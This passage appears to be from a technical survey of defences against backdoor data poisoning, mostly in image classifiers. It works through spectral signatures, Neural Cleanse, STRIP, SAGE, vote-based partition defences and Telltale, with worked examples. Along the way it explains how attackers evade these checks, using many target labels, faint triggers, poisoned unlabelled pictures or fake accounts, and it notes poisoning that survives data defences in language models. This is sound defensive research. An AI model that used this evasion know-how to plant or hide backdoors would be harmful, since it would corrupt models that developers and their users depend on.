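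| Example | Poisoned share of class | Sufficient distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pictures, one target label | 9.1% | 8.1 σ |
| 1,000 pictures, ten target labels | 2% | 17.3 σ |
| 500 pictures, ten target labels | 1% | 24.5 σ |

The method may still work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. In the table, spreading the same 500 pictures over ten labels triples the distance needed for the guarantee. Tran and colleagues tested only 5% and 10% poison, so their experiments do not show how the method performs at 1%.

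Activation clustering probably becomes less reliable too. If only 50 of 5,000 pictures are poisoned, k-means may split the class along some larger natural difference, such as birds in the air and birds on the ground. Both groups would then be large, and neither would look suspicious. Detection was also easier in the original image tests, because all the poisoned pictures in a class came from one other class. An attacker who wants to make the model give any picture any chosen label needs poisoned pictures from many classes, and these pictures have less in common apart from the trigger.

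A person can still find a visible square when the poison is spread out, because 1% of the whole pool is poisoned in either case. Someone who looks at 300 random pictures from all 50,000 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one with a white square and a false label.

MNIST pictures have dark corners, so a short program that lists every picture with a bright corner will find all the poison, whatever its labels. Photographs take more work, but a sharp-edged square at the same pixels in dozens of unrelated pictures is still conspicuous. This kind of search is much less useful against faint triggers such as those in SFIBA.

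### Comparing with 22 verified pictures

Spectral signatures and activation clustering need no verified examples. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) study how much a defender gains from verifying a few. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

Twenty-two pictures are too few to train a detector, so Han and colleagues train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to pictures of the same class. They then compare each unchecked picture x with the verified pictures xⱼ. With gⱼ = 1 for a verified poisoned picture and gⱼ = 0 for a clean one, the score is

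g(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the features, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender removes x if its score is at least 0.5. For example, let τ be 10, and suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 2e⁸ / (2e⁸ + 20e⁵) = 0.67, so the defender removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, its score would be 0.42 and the defender would keep it.

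Han and colleagues tested this on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each with 500 poisoned pictures in one class. Three use Nguyen and colleagues' method of stamping the most unusual pictures in a class. The fourth, Narcissus, computes a faint pattern that already resembles the target class. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SAGE |
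|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Unusual pictures, BadNets patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Unusual pictures, blended pattern | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Unusual pictures, wavy stripes | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering did not help against the three attacks that stamp unusual pictures, even though 10% of the class was poisoned, so it can fail for reasons other than a small poisoned share. SAGE reduced the success rates of all four attacks, but they still worked between an eighth and almost half of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points for Narcissus and by at most 0.5 points for the others. Another method, FLARE, reduced success rates to about 10% or less but cut clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

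The two confirmed poisoned pictures may be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures that had altered features but correct labels. Dirty-label pictures with a white square would be much easier to confirm. But with ten target labels and ten different marks, the defender might need a confirmed example of each, and the experiments covered only one target label at a time.

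Data cleaning can also fail to protect language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoning survived 11 data-level defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures.

### The smallest mark for each label

A user who downloads a trained network may never see its training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, is designed for this situation and needs only the network and some correctly labelled clean pictures. It relies on how little a picture must change to trigger a backdoor. Making the network label every picture "bird" normally takes a large change, but a small mark is enough if the network has a backdoor for "bird".

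For each label c, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimize

ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · t), c) + λ · |m|

averaged over the clean pictures x. The first term is small when the stamped pictures receive label c. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the mark covers. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the mark still sends more than 99% of pictures to c. They repeat this for every label and check whether any of the marks is unusually small.

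They judge this with the median, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the mark sizes from their own median. Each label then gets the score

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its mark is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

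In the original tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in the network for YouTube faces. A full search of that network took 5.2 hours, but Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early for labels that did not look suspicious.

They assume that most labels are clean, reasoning that an attacker would not risk detection by planting many backdoors. But planting more backdoors can make this test less likely to detect any.

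### The score on ten invented marks

Suppose a network has ten labels and the defender finds marks of the following sizes, in pixels. In the first row only label 3 has a backdoor, and in the second row all ten labels do.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One infected label | 52 | 61 | 48 | 14 | 66 | 57 | 70 | 55 | 63 | 59 |
| Ten infected labels | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 15 |

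With one infected label, the two middle sizes are 57 and 59, so the median is 58. The distances from 58, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 44. Their median is 5.5, which is the MAD. Label 3 therefore has a score of

|14 − 58| / (1.4826 × 5.5) = 44 / 8.15 = 5.4

This is well above 2. The next highest score is 1.5, for label 6, so the defender flags label 3 and nothing else.

With ten infected labels, the median is 14 and the MAD is 1. Label 3 still has a mark of 14 pixels, but its score is now |14 − 14| / 1.48 = 0. The smallest marks, at 12 pixels, score only 2 / 1.48 = 1.3, so the defender flags no labels.

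The flag disappears before every label is infected. In the next table, infected labels have the sizes from the second row, and the other labels have the sizes from the first.

| Infected labels | Median | MAD | Score of label 3 | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 3 to 6 | 50 | 12 | 2.02 | 3 |
| 3 to 7 | 32 | 19 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 to 9 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

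Each extra backdoor lowers the median mark size and at first spreads the sizes out. When half the labels are infected, the median falls in the gap between the small and large marks, far from every mark's size. When all the labels are infected, a small mark is no longer unusual.

The search for marks still works here, even though the score fails. The smallest mark in a clean network for the same task might be 48 pixels, so a defender with such a network for comparison could see that ten marks of 12 to 16 pixels are suspicious.

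With only two labels, the score is useless even against a single backdoor because it is always 0.67, as Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it. That distance is also the MAD, so the two cancel and the score is 1 / 1.4826.

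### Networks with several infected labels

Wang and colleagues tested this weakness by planting several backdoors in one network, each with its own colour pattern and target label. Their method could detect the backdoors up to these limits:

| Pictures | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |
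| Portraits | 65 | 24 | 37% |

The limits are below half, as in the invented example. Beyond the limit on traffic signs, the search still found smaller marks for all the infected labels than for the clean ones, and the marks looked like the real triggers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the marks by eye or retrain the network to ignore all of them. When they retrained a traffic-sign network with all 43 labels infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

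When a trigger works in several positions but always leads to the same label, a single search may not find every position. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares for one label, in the corners, along the edges and in the centre. A single search found and removed only one, but after three rounds of searching and retraining, all nine had success rates below 5%.

The attack that hides patterns in the red, green and blue values of a picture gave a more mixed result. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* reports that Neural Cleanse passed a CIFAR-10 network with three target labels as clean, with a highest score of 1.65. On ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, the method correctly flagged target labels 0 and 2, but missed target label 1 and wrongly flagged label 7. The marks it recovered looked nothing like the real triggers.

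The paper counts both results as failures of the defence. That is fair if the defender repairs only the flagged labels, because the backdoor for label 1 would survive. But a defender who rejects any network with a flagged label would have made the right decision on Tiny ImageNet.

The number of labels is probably not the main reason for the misses. Three infected labels out of ten was still within Neural Cleanse's limit on MNIST. The single-target version of this attack also escaped detection, with scores of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on Tiny ImageNet. Neural Cleanse searches for marks that cover few pixels, but these patterns are faint and spread out. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, also report that hidden triggers defeated it.

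Qiu and colleagues used a small, visible trigger, a white square or triangle, to plant backdoors with one target label in four deep networks, each trained on two datasets. Neural Cleanse told the backdoored network from the clean one in only one of the eight cases. It flagged both networks in two cases and neither in the other five. A low Neural Cleanse score is therefore weak evidence that a network is clean, even if the attacker uses only one target label.

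### Blending each incoming picture

*STRIP*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues, checks pictures while the network is in use. The defender makes many copies of an incoming picture, blends each with a different clean picture, and classifies them all. If the original is a clean 8, the predicted labels vary with the digits blended in, but if it carries a trigger for 7, the network keeps predicting 7.

The defender measures this variation by its entropy. In a simple version, where pᵢ is the share of copies that receive label i,

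H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if the model labels every copy a 7, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3, if its answers are spread evenly over the ten digits. The defender rejects pictures whose entropy is below a threshold. Gao, Xu and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of clean pictures, and fewer than 1% of triggered pictures overall then got through. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, they separated clean from triggered pictures perfectly.

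STRIP compares blended copies of one picture and does not compare labels, so ten infected labels do not make one another harder to detect the way they do with Neural Cleanse. A mark that selects "truck" should keep the answer at "truck" whatever other marks the network has learned. The all-to-all attack is harder to detect because STRIP targets triggers that have the same effect on every picture, and in this attack blending in another digit can change the answer.

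Salem and colleagues, who used the trigger's position to select among all the labels, report that their attacks evaded STRIP and Neural Cleanse. But they also varied the trigger's pattern and position for each label, so this result does not show that the number of labels explains the evasion.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Most of these tests involve a handful of networks that the researchers trained themselves. TrojAI, a US research programme that began in 2020, gives a broader view because it had teams examine thousands of models. It dealt mainly with finished models, and inspecting data for poison was largely outside its scope.

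In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it on any input. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

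Weight analysis with reference models might help against attacks with many target labels, because the defender compares the suspect model with other models instead of comparing its labels with each other. Trigger inversion can also remain useful if the defender does not rely only on differences between labels.

Detection methods did not carry over easily from one kind of AI to another. Methods for images, for example, often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible text triggers to search. They also call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. Retraining can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be sure that nothing remains, so even the 2.83% attack success rate after Wang and colleagues' repair does not prove that the network was clean.

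Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend that organisations choose their data sources carefully, check where models come from, filter inputs, and monitor models in use.

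## Defences that use who supplied what: 2017 to 2026

The checks in the previous section don't consider who supplied each example. A malicious contributor can alter only the examples they supply, so a developer who records the source of each example can test each contributor's data separately or limit its influence.

### Training with and without each source

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing each source by leaving it out. They had in mind data from many sensors or user accounts, some of which an attacker has taken over. The developer has a reliable record of every example's source and a small set T of trusted examples. For each source i, the developer

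1. trains a model f on all the untrusted data D;
2. trains another model f₋ᵢ on D without that source's share Dᵢ;
3. discards Dᵢ for good if f₋ᵢ is more accurate on T than f.

In one experiment, two compromised devices out of the twelve supplied 200 of the 1,000 artificial data points. Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20%. With 280 trusted points, the method recovered nearly all of this loss. In a similar test with 100 points per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

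The method also has a version for developers with no trusted data, who set aside half of each source's examples for evaluation. When they test a source, they must leave its examples out of both the training half and the evaluation half. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison only from training seemed to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned labels in the evaluation half still counted as correct. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

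A backdoor can easily pass this test. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to make the model useless, so their rule checks for a loss of overall accuracy. The digit backdoors of Gu and colleagues raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, which is less than one extra error on 280 trusted images. An attacker who also supplies good images is even less likely to be caught, because removing the attacker's data may lower accuracy.

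The same two models could also be used to check contributor i's labels. The model f₋ᵢ was not trained on contributor i's false labels, so it should classify their stamped truck as a truck even though it is labelled "bird". In the earlier example, where 500 of a contributor's 1,000 pictures were mislabelled, its predictions would differ from about half of the labels. This check would not expose clean-label poison, and it might also flag an honest contributor with unusual pictures.

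### One model for each contributor

Dawson and colleagues do not try to identify the attacker. Their 2022 defence keeps each contributor's labels away from all but one model:

1. Take one contributor's pictures and labels.
2. Add everyone else's pictures without their labels.
3. Train a model on this mixture.
4. Repeat for each contributor, then classify every new picture with all the models and combine their answers.

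Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled pictures. For colour pictures, Dawson and colleagues used the FixMatch algorithm. When the model is confident about an unlabelled picture, FixMatch uses the model's answer as the label and trains on it. This can work with very few real labels. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, cite an accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled pictures and about 50,000 unlabelled ones.

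Suppose there are five contributors, and the third has stamped a white square on some pictures and labelled them "bird". The five models then classify a picture of a truck:

| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck | truck, 5–0 |
| Stamped truck | truck | truck | bird | truck | truck | truck, 4–1 |

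The backdoor in model 3 works, but the other models outvote it. Two malicious contributors with the same trigger and target would still lose 3–2, and three would win. Two could also win if a clean model mistook this truck for a bird.

In their experiments, Dawson and colleagues combined the answers using OpinionRank, a method for extracting reliable labels from unreliable experts, rather than a majority vote. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data. The table gives accuracy on clean and stamped test pictures, averaged over five runs. With three attackers, the range covers their three triggers.

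| Dataset | Attackers | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, stamped | One model per contributor, clean | One model per contributor, stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.03% | 9.81% | 97.58% | 97.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 87.28% | 12.29% | 93.40% | 93.41% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 93.50% | 0.48% | 98.06% | 97.59% |
| MNIST | 3 | 99.1% | 9.8–10.2% | 95.1% | 93.9–95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 84.0% | 6.5–11.5% | 92.6% | 92.5–92.6% |
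| Traffic signs | 3 | 93.9% | 0.7–5.2% | 97.5% | 96.9–97.0% |

With one attacker, the models together classified 97.14% of stamped digits correctly, so the attack succeeded at most about 3% of the time. Results with two attackers were similar.

The defence seems to work even when three of the five contributors are malicious, but this result depends on how they attacked. Each attacker gave all their pictures the same label, so the model trained on them learned only one class and presumably returned it for every picture, stamped or not. The three attackers chose different targets (classes 0, 7 and 4), so the two honest models could win the vote 2–1–1–1. If all three had chosen the same target, their models would have won the majority vote 3–2.

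Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, criticise the usual practice of testing defences against one attack at a time, and show that parallel attacks can plant several backdoors in one model. A voting defence, though, can handle several independent attackers more easily than one attacker who controls several contributors.

The comparison with the ordinary network is also uneven. The ordinary network was a ResNet-18 trained for 30 passes through the data, while the defence used Wide ResNet-28 with FixMatch on the colour pictures, and another semi-supervised method on the digits. The six-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from better training, since dividing the labels among five models should if anything lower accuracy. A fairer baseline would be one FixMatch network trained on everybody's labels. The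 gain on stamped pictures is more convincing, because four of the five models never saw the attacker's false labels.

### A backdoor through unlabelled pictures

Shejwalkar and colleagues showed that a stamp on an unlabelled picture can do harm, whereas Dawson and colleagues, writing in the same year, assume that it is harmless noise. In the Shejwalkar attack, the attacker stamps pictures that show the target class and supplies no labels. The model predicts "bird" for a stamped picture of a bird, is trained on that prediction as the label, and then starts to rely on the stamp as well.

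This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, for most combinations of five semi-supervised algorithms, including FixMatch, and four datasets. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) also poisoned only unlabelled pictures and reported an average success rate of up to 96.9%.

A small mark in a corner does not work here, because these algorithms distort the pictures heavily during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues needed a repetitive pattern across the whole picture. Dawson and colleagues used small marks on pictures of all classes, so their experiments do not test this weakness. The weakness could be serious for their defence, which gives the attacker's pictures to every other contributor's model, so one contributor might influence all five votes.

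The developer can prevent this by training each model only on its own part of the data. Each model then has less to learn from, but the vote comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Why a lead in the vote is a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved such a guarantee without using any record of contributors. They compute a number from each training example (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. They train one model on each part and return the class with the most votes. Each example's assignment depends only on that example, so adding a new one cannot move any others to a different part.

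Adding or removing one example therefore affects one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change with up to

ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

additions or removals, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.)

Suppose 50 models classify a picture, with 30 votes for "truck", 11 for "bird" and nine for other classes. The lead is 19 votes, so ρ is 9. Nine poisoned examples in nine different parts could at worst make the result 21–20, and "truck" would still win. A tenth, in another part, could make "bird" win 21–20. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only four altered examples.

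The argument does not depend on what the poisoned examples look like, so it also covers backdoors. If the models vote on a stamped picture and the winning label's lead is large enough, their answer is the one they would have given without the poison. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this does not help if the stamp also misleads models trained on clean data.

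### What the guarantee costs

More models allow a larger lead, but each model learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured both effects. The last column gives the number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test pictures are classified correctly and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
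| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the developer gives up more than 20 points of accuracy for a guarantee against nine added pictures, whereas Turner and colleagues needed about 75 for a very effective backdoor. The guarantee is a lower limit, so the vote may withstand more poison in practice.

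If the attacker can change labels but not pictures, every model can safely learn from all the pictures, much as in Dawson and colleagues' design. Levine and Feizi's version for this case tolerated 392 false labels on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%, and 176 on traffic signs, with 95.80%. These results are relevant to the malicious annotator in Jha and colleagues, who planted one of the backdoors with 300 false labels. However, the lead in votes may be smaller on stamped pictures than on the clean ones used in these tests.

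Later work has tried to make better use of the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that uses each example in several overlapping training sets. Wang and Feizi also list a two-stage vote and a method that divides the data by time of collection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that room for improvement is limited. If its conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

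Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe this approach as the state of the art for guarantees against general poisoning, but they question the need for so many models, at least against false labels. The original proof assumes that a single false label can change a model's vote. They instead use a theory of extremely wide networks to calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, ten models tolerated a median of 219 false labels, while 1,000 models tolerated 173. Both figures are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different kind of model, so the main gain is that the developer needs far fewer models. The calculation does not cover altered pictures, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

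Training many models need not take longer than training one large model. Wang and Feizi divided ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, among up to 16 models, and made each network narrower as the number of models grew. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. However, classifying the test pictures took about six to eight times as long, because every model has to process every picture.

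### Counting people instead of pictures

Levine and Feizi's rule spreads a contributor's examples across the models. If someone supplies 500 poisoned pictures to a pool of 50,000 and the developer divides the pool among 50 models, each model gets about ten of them. The contributor could in principle influence every vote, and the guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it holds for only nine changes.

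If the developer instead divides the data by contributor and trains each model only on its own part, the same proof applies to the number of dishonest contributors. If five models all agree, their prediction can tolerate two dishonest contributors, since (5 − 0) / 2 rounds down to 2, however many pictures each of them poisoned. This suits the threat model much better, but only if each contributor is a separate person with enough varied data.

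An attacker may be able to pose as several people. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) notes that someone can inject malicious data into a system trained on user data "simply by creating a user account". Suppose five honest contributors supply 10,000 pictures each, and an attacker opens six accounts with 100 pictures each. The attacker then has 1.2% of the data but six of the 11 votes. The honest models would usually still win the vote on clean pictures, because the attacker's poorly trained models would probably spread their mistakes over several classes. But all six of the attacker's models could vote for the target when a picture is stamped.

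The developer could check identities or group accounts by something harder to fake. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest location or firmware version as alternatives to the user account, but leave attacks by colluding sources to future work. Weighting votes by the amount of data would weaken small false accounts but give a large malicious supplier more power.

Real contributions also vary much more in size than those in the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, where every share was between 10% and 35%. A model trained on one volunteer's dozen photographs would be almost useless. The developer could instead combine volunteers into 50 groups and train a model on each group's photographs. One account could then spoil only one model, but an attacker with accounts in 25 or more groups might control at least half the votes.

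When only one contributor supplies a class, the other models will usually outvote that contributor's model on it, even if the contributor is honest. The botanist in the earlier example sends in the only photographs of a rare plant, so no other model has a label for it. Dawson and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the data at random, which gave every contributor pictures of all classes. Spreading the botanist's photographs among the models would also solve it, but would spread any poison in them too.

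All of these methods need reliable records of who supplied the data. Dawson and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, because image databases often tag each picture with its contributor. Such tags may be missing from an old public dataset or a collection of pictures from the web. When one person takes a photograph and another labels it, the developer needs a record of both people, since either could be the attacker.

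### Many target labels, still one vote

If the developer trains a separate model on each contributor's data and has the models vote, the number of target labels one attacker chooses makes no difference. The attacker's model may contain ten backdoors, one for each position of the mark, but it still has only one vote on each picture. This is an advantage over Neural Cleanse, which can miss small marks when most labels have one.

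Using several target labels may even make the attack harder when the poisoned examples are split among many models. In the earlier ten-region example, the attacker poisoned 1,000 pictures, 100 for each label. Splitting them among 50 models gives each model about two examples per label, compared with 20 if all the pictures had the same target. The formal guarantee does not reflect this difference because it counts every added picture equally.

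The number of models an attacker must corrupt depends on which label they want. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish between forcing any change in the output and forcing a particular one. In the vote with 30 for "truck" and 11 for "bird", ten corrupted models are enough to make "bird" win. If "ship" has one vote, the attacker needs 15 to make it win, because 14 would leave "truck" ahead by 16 to 15. An attacker who wants to be able to force any label therefore needs enough corrupted models for the label furthest behind "truck".

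Ghitu and Wicker developed this method for language models, where many changes of wording are harmless and a few are dangerous. Dividing the training data among models that vote also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Responses are still slow because every model in the vote has to process the text.

### How the loss on each example changes during training

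Companies that collect data from crowds have too many contributors to train a separate model for each one. Slides by Gao, Peng and colleagues give the example of a data company with six million freelancers. Their method, Telltale, trains a single network on the pooled data. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), which presents Telltale, assumes that some contributors are malicious and that the company wants to clean the data once before selling it.

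Telltale relies on the loss of each training example, which changes from one pass through the data to the next. Poisoned examples can follow a different course from clean ones, but not in a consistent direction. For a white square with a false label, the loss was lower than for clean pictures. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it was higher. A simple threshold would therefore miss some attacks, so the method compares the whole sequence:

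1. Train a network as usual and record every example's loss after each pass.
2. Keep only the part of the record after training has nearly levelled off, where the differences are clearest.
3. Use a small neural network to compress each record and reduce its noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the record as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
5. Group similar records with DBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of groups in advance, and remove the outliers.

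DBSCAN can leave a clean dataset in one group. When Gao, Peng and colleagues used k-means instead, it wrongly flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. A partial backdoor works only on pictures of one class, in this case aeroplanes. The adaptive attack adds stamped pictures with correct labels to make the poison harder to separate.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
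|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Blended picture | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| No attack | 0% | – | 1.24% |

The paper's abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false alarm rate in any test, but the last two rows have higher rates. It also gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate, but the method found only 94.65% of the poison in a set of spoken digits. These are still strong results for a method that needs no verified examples.

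Even with a low false-alarm rate, a defence can flag more clean pictures than poisoned ones. The Narcissus attack used 25 poisoned pictures. Gao, Peng and colleagues found 24 of them, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.61% they would also have flagged about 300 clean ones. On the clean dataset, the method would flag about 620 pictures. The company can do without these pictures, but it should not accuse a contributor because of a single flag.

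Telltale does not use records of who supplied each picture, but they could make its results easier to interpret. At the clean dataset's rate, Telltale would flag about 12 of an honest contributor's 1,000 pictures. It would flag nearly all of the 500 pictures that the malicious contributor stamped and mislabelled, and might flag about three times the usual number from someone who poisoned only 25.

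Gao, Peng and colleagues did not test attacks with many target labels. Spreading the poison over ten classes can hide it from spectral signatures, but should not hide it from their method, which does not search each class separately. However, the network would have fewer examples of each trigger to learn from, which could affect how the loss on those examples changes during training.
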